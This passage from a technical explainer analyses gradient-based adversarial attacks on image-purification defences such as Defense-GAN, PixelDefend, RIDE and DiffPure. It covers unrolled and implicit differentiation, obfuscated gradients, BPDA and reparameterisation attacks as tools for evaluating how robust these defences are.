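For a projection loop, there is a way to skip the steps altogether. If the loop has converged to a minimum z*, the gradient ∇_z E(x, z*) is zero. It has to stay zero when x changes slightly and z* moves with it, so the two effects on the gradient must cancel:

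H · D − 2Jᵀ = 0, and therefore D = 2H⁻¹Jᵀ.

In the toy example this gives 2 · 2/8 = 0.5, the derivative of a perfect projection. The formula doesn't contain L, and the attacker needs only the final z. The attacker can avoid inverting H by solving Hw = v for w, where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to z*, and returning 2Jw. If H is positive definite, as it is at a well-behaved minimum, the conjugate gradient method can solve this system using only Hessian-vector products.

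But the defence stops after L steps, so its projection isn't perfect. After three steps, the toy loop's true derivative is 0.496, while implicit differentiation gives 0.5. That gap is harmless, but others may not be. The formula also fails if H has no inverse, for example because changing z in some direction leaves the generated image unchanged.

In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022) studied loops that minimise quadratic functions. They found that a large step size makes the unrolled derivative eventually converge quickly, but possibly only after a very long initial phase. During this phase, the unrolled derivative can move away from the solution's derivative even while the loop itself gets closer to the solution.

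Mehmood and colleagues extended the analysis beyond quadratics. If each step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most ρ, where ρ < 1, their upper bound on the derivative's error after k steps contains a term proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹, which grows before it shrinks. For ρ = 0.9, kρᵏ⁻¹ peaks at about 4 near k = 10 and is negligible by k = 200. For ρ = 0.99, it peaks at about 37 near k = 100 and is still 27 at k = 200. A slow loop can therefore stop while its derivative is far from the one that implicit differentiation gives. But this is only an upper bound, and a GAN objective with many local minima doesn't meet its assumptions, so it is only a rough guide to what can happen in Defense-GAN.

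Both of these groups wanted the derivative of the exact solution and treated the unrolled derivative as an approximation to it. For an attacker, the unrolled gradient is the exact one, because the classifier receives the output of the L-step loop.

Defense-GAN's optimisation loop doesn't appear to have converged at 200 steps. Classifier F's accuracy on reconstructed clean MNIST images rose from 98.6% at 200 steps to 99.6% at 1,600. An attacker who used implicit differentiation at 200 steps would be assuming that the loop had converged, which it probably hasn't.

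Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can go badly wrong. They studied deep equilibrium models, which are classifiers that apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The gradients of these models are usually computed by implicit differentiation. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples, allowing only eight forward iterations. Its state never settled, and at every iteration, applying the layer once more changed the state by more than 75% of the new state's size.

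This model's accuracy was 78.2% with no attack and 80.0% under a ten-step PGD attack with implicit gradients, so the attack slightly raised accuracy. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps made no difference. Backpropagating through a few extra iterations from the final state instead reduced accuracy to 37.1%, and an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 6.0%. The model had been trained with the same faulty implicit gradients, which may have made it especially resistant to attacks that use them, so the gap could be smaller for a defence that was never trained against attacks.

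To save memory, Mehmood and colleagues recommend unrolling only the last part of the loop. This can work for a projection loop because x enters at every step. In the toy example, unrolling the last two of the three steps gives a gradient of 0.48, compared with 0.496 for all three. If x is only the starting point, as in basic diffusion and Langevin purification, the gradient is zero because the backward pass stops before it reaches x.

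## When the gradient can be computed but does not help

An attacker with an ordinary graphics card can compute the exact gradient of a 200-step loop. The loop can then obstruct the attack only if the fourth premise holds, which is that the gradient is a poor guide to adversarial examples. This is possible, since *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of loop whose derivatives are correct but of little use for optimisation.

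### Obfuscated gradients

A model shows "gradient masking" when it has no useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. Training can produce this by accident. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguished three types.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels shatters the gradient because the rounding function is a staircase, with a derivative of zero on each step and none at the edges. Athalye and colleagues also apply the term to differentiable defences where following the gradient doesn't raise the loss over longer distances. One example is a detector that measures how far an image lies from its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Its gradient accounts only for the current neighbours, which change as the image moves.

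**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time. A gradient from one run of the defence applies only to that run, so attackers average gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues say that vanishing and exploding gradients often arise when a defence evaluates a network repeatedly and feeds each output into the next evaluation. They put PixelDefend and Defense-GAN in this group.

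Depth makes vanishing and exploding possible, but whether either happens depends on the factors in the product.

### A long loop with a usable gradient

Take the simplest possible generator, G(z) = z, with single numbers for z and x and a step size of 0.1. The squared distance (z − x)² has a second derivative of 2, so each step multiplies the previous derivative by 1 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.8. The rule for the derivative of z with respect to x becomes

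Dₜ₊₁ = 0.8Dₜ + 0.2, with D₀ = 0, and therefore D_L = 1 − 0.8ᴸ.

The derivative is 0.996 after 25 steps and differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ after 200. As in the earlier single-pixel example, a longer loop brings the derivative closer to 1, the derivative of a perfect copy. The last 20 steps contribute almost 99% of the derivative.

The same holds for images with many pixels if the generator is linear. Let G(z) = Wz, where W is a matrix with independent columns. Once the loop has converged, its reconstruction of x is Px, where

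P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

The matrix P is the orthogonal projector onto the generator's range, the set of images the generator can produce. It preserves any change to x that stays within the range and removes any change at right angles to it. Since Px is linear in x, its derivative is P, so the attacker's gradient is P times the gradient of the classifier's loss.

A two-pixel image shows why this gradient is valuable. Suppose the generator can only produce images whose two pixels are equal, so the projection replaces both pixels with their average. Suppose the classifier's loss has the gradient (3, −1). An attacker who ignores the loop raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. The average stays the same, so the projection erases the attack. An attacker who differentiates through the loop multiplies (3, −1) by the projection matrix P, gets (1, 1), and raises both pixels by ε. The projection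 preserves this change, and the loss rises by 3ε − ε = 2ε.

In the linear case, the exact gradient leaves out the directions that the defence would erase. Following it leads to an attack that the bare classifier's gradient misses, however long the loop is.

The gradient is still correct when the loop stops early. Let s be a singular value of W, which measures how strongly the generator stretches one direction of z. Along the matching direction in the image, the derivative of the reconstruction after L steps is 1 − (1 − 2ηs²)ᴸ. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.1, each factor is 0.998, and the derivative after 200 steps is only 0.33. This matches the reconstruction's actual behaviour, since it responds only a third as much in that direction as it would if the loop ran to convergence.

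### Loops that amplify small changes

The squared distance to a linear generator's output never curves downwards, but with a neural network it can, because the Hessian then includes the generator's second derivatives multiplied by the reconstruction error. If the curvature is −2 instead of 2, each factor becomes 1.2, and 200 of them multiply to about 7 × 10¹⁵.

The toy generator G(z) = z² behaves this way. With x = 1, the second derivative of the objective is 12z² − 4, which is negative when z lies between about −0.58 and 0.58. Near z = 0.01 the factor is about 1.4, but z also grows about 1.4-fold per step, so a loop starting there leaves the region after about twelve steps. It then settles at z = 1, where the factor is 0.2, and the later steps cancel the amplification. Getting 200 consecutive factors of 1.2 would require a loop that never settled or one that stayed exactly on a ridge.

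Even a loop that settles can give an unhelpful gradient if a tiny change to the input changes where it settles. Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with a packing problem. They put disks of two sizes in a box, used an optimiser to move them towards the nearest low-energy arrangement, and differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. The diameter affects every step of the optimisation, as x does in Defense-GAN.

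Earlier researchers had used the gradient successfully when the disks started close to a stable packing, where small changes lead to the same packing. Metz and colleagues started the disks at random, so small changes led to quite different packings. The variance of the gradient across random starts grew quickly over the 256 steps they ran, especially for the smallest disks, although the average energy over many starts remained smooth.

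Defense-GAN resembles the second case, since its runs begin from random vectors and the objective has many minima. Samangouei and colleagues found that when Defense-GAN ran for 100 steps from a single start, Model F labelled only 70.4% of clean MNIST images correctly, against 98.1% with ten starts. So single runs often end in poor minima. These figures don't show how often a small change in x changes where a run ends, though. Taking the best of ten runs should also make the final image less sensitive to any one of them.

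Whether a long loop is chaotic can depend on its parameters. In another experiment, Metz and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier with an optimiser that was itself a neural network, and differentiated the training loss with respect to that optimiser's weights. The variance of the gradient grew modestly with the number of steps at some settings of the weights and exploded at others. They chose their illustration of the instability from ten candidates, and the loss was flat and well-behaved along many of the random directions they tried.

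The theory of recurrent networks, which apply the same layer again and again, describes this with the Lyapunov exponent, the average amount by which the logarithm of a tiny difference grows per step. If every step multiplies the difference by 0.8, the exponent is about −0.22, and if every step multiplies it by 1.2, the exponent is about 0.18. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) links these exponents to the singular values of the product of Jacobians. According to a theorem in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021), gradients inevitably diverge if the network's states converge to a chaotic attractor, a bounded region in which nearby paths keep separating. The theorem doesn't apply to a descent loop that converges to a minimum, because the loop ends at a point and any chaotic behaviour occurs before it converges.

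An enormous gradient is not a problem in itself, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of its entries. What matters is how far the direction remains valid. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the function

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1,

which is a broad valley covered in ripples. The ripples always have the same height, but their slope grows with w. With w = 314, for example, the ripples reach a slope of about 10, while the valley's own slope never exceeds 0.2 between x = −10 and x = 10. The derivative is exact at every point, yet its sign depends almost entirely on which side of a ripple x happens to be.

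Metz and colleagues found that when a function has rapid ripples and gradients are averaged over small random shifts of x, a gradient estimated from function values alone has lower variance than one computed from derivatives. However, estimates from function values get worse as the number of dimensions rises, and an attacker has to estimate a derivative for every pixel.

### Flat gradients and sudden jumps

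If x is only the starting point of the loop, the derivative of the loop's output with respect to x is the product of all L factors. If none of them exceeds 0.8 in size, the derivative after 200 steps is at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

A derivative this small reflects the loop's real behaviour. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that when the product vanishes, the final state no longer depends on the earlier one. The network is close to an attractor that it would have reached from any nearby state. This is partly what the designer of a purification defence wants, because the loop removes sufficiently small changes.

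But the neighbourhood may be much smaller than the attacker's limit. Pascanu and colleagues describe the state space as divided into basins, each with its own attractor. Even a small step from one basin into another changes the final state a great deal.

Suppose a loop replaces a single pixel value x with 1.1x − 0.1x³ at each step. Starting values between 0 and 1 move towards 1, and those between −1 and 0 move towards −1. If the starting value is 0.02, the output after 200 steps is 1 to many decimal places, and its derivative with respect to the starting value is less than 10⁻¹². Lowering the starting value by 0.03 makes it negative and changes the output to −1, but someone who looked only at the derivative would conclude that the loop is almost perfectly robust.

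Whether an attack finds this jump depends on how it uses the gradient:

- PGD looks only at the sign. The derivative is tiny but positive, so an attacker who wants a lower output moves x downwards by a full step each time and soon crosses zero.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack weighs the gradient against the size of the change. With plain gradient descent and any ordinary weighting, it would hardly move.

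Even PGD needs a gradient that the computer can represent. In single precision, 0.8ᴸ rounds to zero before L reaches 500. In an image with thousands of pixels, the signs of many tiny derivatives also may not point towards the nearest boundary. A vanishing gradient therefore hampers some attacks more than others, and it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

Defense-GAN's reconstruction can also jump as x changes, even though x enters its loop at every step. The defence keeps the best of ten runs, and the gradient is computed only through that run. If a change in x makes a different run the best, the classifier receives a different reconstruction, and the gradient does not account for the switch.

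### Energy networks with no curvature

Some loops have a gradient that neither vanishes nor explodes and is still uninformative. Each step of the Langevin defence that Du and colleagues attacked replaces the image x with

x − (η²/2) ∇U(x) + ηn,

where U is the learned energy and n is random noise. The Jacobian of this step is I − (η²/2)∇²U. With leaky ReLUs, U consists of flat facets, so all 1,500 factors are the identity almost everywhere. As Du and colleagues note, the exact gradient is then equivalent to the one from BPDA, an attack that replaces the loop with a simpler function on the backward pass.

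The loop still changes the image a great deal. For example, a noiseless loop with the energy U(x) = |x| for a single number x might move x by 0.1 towards zero at each step. The derivative of every step is 1, except at zero. After ten steps, every starting value between −1 and 1 is within 0.1 of zero, so the loop has shrunk an interval of length 2 to one of length 0.2, yet its derivative is still 1 almost everywhere. Plotted against the starting value, the output is a sawtooth that rises with a slope of 1 and repeatedly drops by 0.2, and the derivative does not capture those drops.

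This problem is closer to a shattered gradient than to a vanishing one, and making the loop shorter wouldn't fix it. Du and colleagues replaced the leaky ReLU with a smooth activation function whose slope rises from about 0.02 for negative inputs to about 1 for positive ones, with most of the rise within 0.01 of zero. The leaky ReLU bends at a single point, but the smooth function bends over a small interval, where its second derivative is not zero. On the smooth network, the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps was a far better guide for the attacker than the BPDA gradient, so a very long loop that starts from x can evidently have a useful gradient.

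Du and colleagues also suggest that the leaky ReLU's gradient decays because its slope of 0.05 for negative inputs multiplies across layers. Five such layers would multiply the gradient by about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This explanation is less convincing than the missing second derivative because it assumes that every unit along the path has a negative input. The smooth replacement also has an even lower slope for negative inputs, so by this reasoning the smooth network should have been harder to attack with gradients.

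The exact gradient fails on the leaky network, but this is no evidence that the network is robust. The successful attack on the smooth network doesn't prove that the leaky one is equally weak either, because Du and colleagues trained only the smooth network and took the leaky one, already trained, from earlier work. An attacker could test this by creating adversarial images on the smooth network and submitting them to the leaky one.

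Diffusion defences avoid the problem because the denoising network itself outputs the direction of each step. Only the network's first derivatives therefore enter the Jacobian, and those are informative even in a ReLU network.

### Symptoms in Defense-GAN's own results

An evaluator who can't tell from the design whether a defence has obfuscated gradients can look for signs of them in the results. Athalye and colleagues list five, with the caution that they may not fit every case:

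- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well.
- **An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.** With unlimited changes, the attacker could turn any image into one of another class.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
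- **Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.** A substantially larger limit should make an attack substantially more successful.

The same warning sign, a black-box attack that beats the white-box one, had already appeared with thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. After adversarial training, its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues then designed a better white-box attack that cut accuracy to 30%, so the original white-box figure was at least 50 points too high.

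Defense-GAN shows the same sign. In the black-box tests by Samangouei and colleagues, the attacker trained a substitute network, starting from only 150 images, and ran FGSM on it. These tests used the same limit of 0.3, 200 steps and ten restarts as the white-box tests. The table gives Defense-GAN's percentage accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The two black-box figures come from different substitutes.

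| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8 | 93.1 and 91.4 | 87.9 | 58.6 and 47.9 |
| B | 95.6 | 90.6 and 88.4 | 62.9 | 49.4 and 37.2 |
| C | 98.9 | 93.6 and 92.2 | 89.6 | 52.9 and 48.7 |
| D | 98.0 | 92.7 and 91.6 | 87.5 | 57.8 and 40.1 |

Against the defence with a loop, black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than white-box FGSM in all 16 comparisons. Without a defence, white-box FGSM was the stronger attack. It cut classifier A's accuracy on MNIST to 21.7%, while the black-box attacks left it at 63.4% and 54.3%. White-box FGSM was also stronger against MagNet, which has no loop. Classifier A's accuracy there was 19.1% under the white-box attack and 69.4% and 67.1% under the black-box ones. So the reversal doesn't come simply from white-box FGSM being a weak attack.

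Samangouei and colleagues knew this pattern from other defences. They wrote that adversarial training tends to protect a model better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, and attributed this to gradient masking, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to their own results.

The reversal also puts an upper bound on the defence's white-box robustness, because an attacker who knows the whole system can train a substitute too. Classifier A's robust accuracy at this limit therefore can't be higher than about 91.4% on MNIST or 47.9% on Fashion-MNIST, even if white-box attacks give a higher figure. A limit of 0.3 is very large for Fashion-MNIST, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that such noisy images are hard even for people to classify. But the white-box attacker had the same limit and still left 87.9% of the images correctly classified.

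The other signs are weaker or absent. FGSM, which takes only one step, did very slightly better than Carlini-Wagner against classifiers A and D on MNIST, but the two attacks aren't directly comparable. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, whereas Athalye and colleagues needed an average of only 1.45 to fool an undefended MNIST classifier with an attack that minimised that length. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit, yet it left more than 90% of the MNIST images correctly classified. This matches the third sign, but the attack ran for only 100 steps and may have stopped too soon. Raising the limit did make the black-box attack more successful. On Fashion-MNIST, with 400 steps, Model F's accuracy fell from 88.4% at a limit of 0.1 to 51.3% at 0.3.

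These results show that the white-box attack was weak, but not why. The exact gradient through 200 steps may give poor directions for the attack, as Athalye and colleagues believed. Or the attack may have used the bare classifier's gradient, which is useless in the two-pixel example even though the exact gradient works perfectly there.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by computing the gradient through the full loop, moving the image a short distance along it with the random starts held fixed, and comparing the actual change in the loss with the predicted one. Repeating this at greater distances, up to the attacker's limit, would show how far the prediction holds. If it failed even at the shortest distances, the likely cause would be a mistake in the gradient or rounding error. If it held at first but failed well before the limit, ripples or jumps would be more likely.

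## Attacks that avoid differentiating the loop

An attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss often enough, and there are ways to find one that take less computation than unrolling the loop. The Defense-GAN argument instead assumes that an attacker needs the gradient of the whole pipeline and must unroll the loop to get it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues proposed replacing the loop with a simpler function on the backward pass, or searching only among images that the loop should leave unchanged.

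### A substitute for the backward pass

A purifier should return nearly the same image that it receives, so g(x) ≈ x. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues therefore treat g as the identity function when they differentiate. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image, and applies that gradient to x:

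∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

Each BPDA step runs the loop forward once and backpropagates once through the classifier, and its memory use doesn't grow with L. An exact gradient takes roughly four or five times as much computation as the forward run, so a BPDA step needs several times less. But the attack often needs more steps, because each one is slightly wrong.

The substitute can be any differentiable function that resembles the defence. Against thermometer encoding, for example, Athalye and colleagues replaced the staircase function with a ramp. But the attacker has to run the real defence on the forward pass. Using the substitute in both directions made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend, probably because the attacker then never sees the image the classifier receives.

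How well the identity works as a backward-pass substitute for the loop g depends on g's derivative, which can be very different from the identity's even when g(x) is close to x. For example, rounding a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced brightness levels changes it by at most 1/30, but the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The identity's derivative is wrong here but more useful to the attacker, because raising the pixel far enough does raise the rounded value.

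BPDA's identity approximation works less well for projection loops. With a linear generator, the converged loop's derivative is the projector P, so if v is the classifier's gradient, the attacker's exact gradient is Pv. A BPDA attacker moves along v instead, and the projection removes part of that move. A small move tv changes the loss by about t‖Pv‖², which is never negative but is only ‖Pv‖/‖v‖ times the increase from a move of the same L2 length along the exact gradient.

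In the earlier two-pixel example, this ratio is about 0.45. An L∞ attacker there gains nothing, even by repeating the step, because the projection completely undoes it.

The identity is a good substitute for the loop's derivative if the loop shrinks every direction by a similar factor, even a tiny one, because only the size of the gradient is then wrong. If the loop keeps some directions and discards others, the gradient's direction can be wrong too, which makes the identity a poor substitute.

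### PixelDefend

PixelDefend suits BPDA well because the purified image can't be far from the input. The defence, introduced in *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017), uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel's value from the pixels before it. It works through the image, greedily picking the most probable value for each pixel within a small range around the original. This choice is discrete, so an exact derivative might have been of little use anyway.

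According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. They had relied on vanishing gradients and heavy computation to hinder attacks, but BPDA avoids both. It cut accuracy to 9%, with a classifier that scored 95% when not under attack.

This wasn't an exact replication, because Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later model for which trained weights were available. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it made the classifier no more robust.

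### Searching among images the loop should keep

In reparameterisation, the attacker writes the input as x = h(z) and chooses h so that the loop g leaves the input unchanged, meaning g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The classifier then receives h(z), so the attacker does not need to differentiate the loop.

For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself. The image G(z) is already in the generator's range, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues looked for an adversarial example there by minimising

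‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. They started from the z whose generated image was closest to x. Each step backpropagates through the generator only once, and 50,000 steps took under a minute per image. By the earlier estimate of 2.2 seconds for an exact gradient, a minute would pay for fewer than 30 steps through Defense-GAN's 200-step loop, although the hardware may have differed.

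The search succeeded every time. The average change had an L2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same kind of attack on an undefended MNIST classifier. A perfect projection would therefore force the attacker to change the image somewhat more, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

The real Defense-GAN did stop this attack. Its descent starts from random vectors, without access to the attacker's z, and ends near G(z), not exactly at it. An attack that minimises the change to the image tends to end up just past the classifier's decision boundary, so a small reconstruction error can be enough to undo it.

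Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real procedure with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%. Successful attacks changed the image by an L2 distance of at most about 4.0 (they report 0.0051, which is the distance divided by 784 pixels). They attacked seven defences for relying on obfuscated gradients, and this was the only one they didn't count as fully broken.

### Averaging over the projection's errors

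Carlini presented the rest of the job as an open challenge in a 2018 conference talk. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, took it up. They also searched over z, but they wanted the classifier to mislabel the images around G(z) as well as G(z) itself. Their attack maximises the average of

m(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖)

over random noise τ, while keeping G(z) within an L2 distance of 4.0 from x. Here m is the classifier's score for the best wrong label minus its score for the true one. The added noise always has length σ and stands in for the projection's error. If the defence returns an image slightly off G(z), the classifier should still get it wrong.

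This attack uses expectation over transformation, but it saves compute by averaging over an imitation of the loop's randomness instead of running the loop. Jalal and colleagues drew 100 noise samples at every step. They tested the finished images against the real defence with two sets of loop settings, because Athalye and colleagues had run a much longer loop than the original.

| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Steps in the loop | Restarts | Accuracy |
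|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | 55% |
| Search over z with noise, Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | 3% |
| Search over z with noise, Jalal and colleagues | 200 | 10 | 5% |

With 20,000 steps, noise of length 0.5 was enough. With 200 steps, the reconstructions varied a lot from run to run, and Jalal and colleagues had to search for a suitable σ between 1 and 3.5 for each image. The top of that range is nearly as large as the total change the attacker was allowed to make. The shorter, less accurate loop therefore took more effort to beat, contrary to Samangouei and colleagues' claim that a larger L makes the defence more robust to gradient attacks.

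Defense-GAN's remaining resistance thus came from the loop's inaccuracy, not from the difficulty of unrolling it. The attack that failed in 2018 and the one that worked in 2019 both searched over z, and neither used the loop's gradient. The later attack added the noise, but it also allowed changes of up to 4.0, compared with an average of 2.1 in the earlier attack, so the noise may not fully explain its success. But larger changes also help by pushing the image further past the decision boundary, where the loop's reconstruction errors matter less. These results show that an attacker can do without the exact gradient through 200 steps, but not whether that gradient is useful.

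Jalal and colleagues also showed why improving the descent wouldn't fix this kind of defence. Suppose the loop always returns an image within η of its input, and the attacker moves x by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the reconstructions of the original and altered images are then at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same label to every pair of generated images that close together, no attack can succeed, even if the descent is erratic. Otherwise, the defence has a weakness that a better descent can't remove.

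Jalal and colleagues looked for such pairs on the CelebA face dataset, using a gender classifier without adversarial training. The classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of the pairs that met their distance limit. Yet none of these images changed the complete defence's label. They blamed the imperfect projection, as Athalye and colleagues had in their MNIST experiments.

Reparameterisation needs a set of images that the loop should leave unchanged. A generator supplies one directly, but a purifier that begins by adding fresh noise to x has no obvious equivalent. The attacker then has to use BPDA or differentiate the loop.

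### Deep equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models repeat one layer until its output settles. They are classifiers rather than purifiers, but they use x at every iteration, as a projection loop does. Changing x moves the final state, so the fact that this state attracts nearby states does not by itself make the model robust. Yang and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 92.5% on clean images and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

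The eight-iteration model whose loop never settled was one of several trained on adversarial examples, each with a different number of forward iterations. Each model was attacked with the implicit gradient and with the approximate gradient from a few extra iterations. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Forward iterations | No attack | PGD, implicit gradient | PGD, approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
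| 8 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 37.1 |
| 18 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 81.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| 50 | 73.5 | 37.3 | 36.7 |

With 18 iterations, the loop settled and the gap between the two attacks disappeared. Yang and colleagues also ran SQUARE, the gradient-free random search that had broken the eight-iteration model. It left the 18-iteration model at 47.2%, so the gradient attacks were again stronger, and the longer loop had made the gradients more useful in this case.

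The approximate gradient can produce a stronger attack than the implicit gradient even when the loop converges. Yang and colleagues trained another model using the approximate gradient, and its eight-iteration loop converged. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 48.0% with the implicit gradient and to 42.7% with the approximate one. Computing the implicit gradient with up to 20 iterations instead of seven lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

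A designer can also classify from an early state of the loop instead of the final one. For the 50-iteration model, this gave 87.0% accuracy on clean images and 73.9% under an attack aimed at the final state, which the defence no longer used for classification. When Yang and colleagues estimated gradients at intermediate states, the strongest attack cut accuracy to 12.4%.

Their best defence for a model of this size averaged the states from all iterations. It kept 47.1% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, while an ordinary adversarially trained network with about as many parameters kept 48.5%, so the loop gave the model no advantage. The gradients at intermediate states are only estimates, so a better attack might lower the 47.1%.

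### Defences that hold up against BPDA

A successful BPDA attack is conclusive because the attacker has run the real defence on the altered image and seen the wrong label. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the defence may be robust or the identity function may be a bad substitute for the loop, as it was for the smooth Langevin defence that Du and colleagues attacked. The high accuracy reported for two defences rests mainly on BPDA tests.

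Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019) proposed RIDE in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*. For each image it receives, RIDE trains a new neural network to remove random noise from copies of that image. They had observed that a network fitted to an altered image first comes close to the clean original and only later reproduces the attacker's pattern. RIDE runs five rounds of 2,000 training steps, and after each round it moves the target a tenth of the way towards the network's current estimate. The table gives its accuracy under BPDA.

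| Dataset | L∞ limit | Classifier alone, no attack | RIDE under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 94.8% | 76% |
| ImageNet (2,000 images) | 0.05 | 77.5% | 43% |

The attack used only ten PGD steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in their own attacks and warned that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The test may have been short because RIDE is slow. It takes about 140 seconds to process one ImageNet image, so ten steps on 2,000 images would take about a month on a single graphics card.

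The attacker also gained little from knowing the defence. On ImageNet, a PGD attack that ignored RIDE and targeted the bare classifier reduced accuracy to 47.6%. BPDA reduced it by only another 4.6 points, although the two attacks may not have used the same limit.

Lin and colleagues argued that BPDA fails because RIDE breaks BPDA's assumption about gradients. They called the dependence of the final weights on the image a "hidden function" that an attacker can't easily differentiate. But the function isn't hidden from a white-box attacker, who knows the training procedure and could unroll its 10,000 steps with checkpointing. If an exact gradient takes four to five times as long as the forward run, each one would take 9 to 12 minutes for an ImageNet image, which is slow but possible for a small sample.

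Their own analysis on MNIST suggests that the attack's search got stuck. They gave the attacked images to the classifier without RIDE, and it still labelled about 98% of them correctly. They took this as a sign that RIDE hinders the gradients and keeps the attacked images cleaner. Even if they are right, adversarial examples may still exist within the limit.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence more thoroughly. The defence adds noise to an image, denoises it with a learned model, and measures the error, which is how far the result is from the starting image. It then searches for a nearby image with a low average error, taking 232 steps with steadily decreasing noise. At each step it first moves to a nearby point with higher error and computes the descent direction there, which steers it away from narrow minima that might be artefacts of the model. The random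 seeds are fixed and the attacker knows them, so the attacker doesn't need to average over randomness.

Hoang and colleagues wrote that they used BPDA with the identity because the iterative optimisation and the clipping make the purifier "not readily differentiable". Neither rules out an exact gradient. Clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and the 232-step loop is about as long as Defense-GAN's. The objective squares an error, so its curvature doesn't vanish even if the denoising network is piecewise linear.

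The CIFAR-10 results depended heavily on the purification radius, the maximum L2 distance PurSAMERE may move an image. The attacker's L∞ limit was 8/255, and BPDA took 20 steps.

| Purification radius | No attack | PGD on the bare classifier | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

BPDA clearly does better than an attack that ignores the purifier, so approximating the purifier with the identity gives the attacker some useful information. Accuracy under BPDA rises with the radius, and there are two possible explanations. A larger radius may let the purifier remove more of the attacker's change. It also lets g(x) move further from x, which makes the identity a worse substitute. At a radius of 3, the purifier can move an image further than the attacker can, since the attacker's largest change, 8/255 to every value,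 has an L2 length of about 1.7.

Hoang and colleagues tried to make up for the approximate gradient by taking more steps. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, accuracy was 67.9%, 16.7 points below the clean accuracy on those images. With 20 steps on the full test set, the drop was 16.6 points. The attack therefore seems to have nearly reached its limit by 20 steps. More steps can average out errors that vary from one step to the next, but they can't correct a direction that is consistently wrong, as in the two-pixel example.

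The PurSAMERE paper describes the fixed-seed setting as giving a reliable lower bound on accuracy under attack. Knowing the seeds removes one reason for an attack to fail, but an attack with an approximate gradient still gives only an upper bound. PurSAMERE's robust accuracy at this limit could therefore be anywhere below about 69%.

Several tests could narrow that range. An evaluator could unroll the 232 steps with checkpointing and run PGD with the exact gradient, or use a random-search attack such as SQUARE, which needs only forward runs. A version of the attack on Defense-GAN might also work. The attacker would look for misclassified images near x that already have a low reconstruction error, because the purifier would probably change them little.

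## Exact-gradient tests of diffusion and Langevin purification

PurSAMERE doesn't include a test with exact gradients, but other researchers have computed them for diffusion and Langevin purifiers. These purifiers add random noise as they run, so an attacker has to handle randomness as well as many steps. Better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best known of these defences, from a reported 71% to about 42%.

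### Purifying with noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, without adversarial examples. DiffPure first adds noise to the input in one go:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n.

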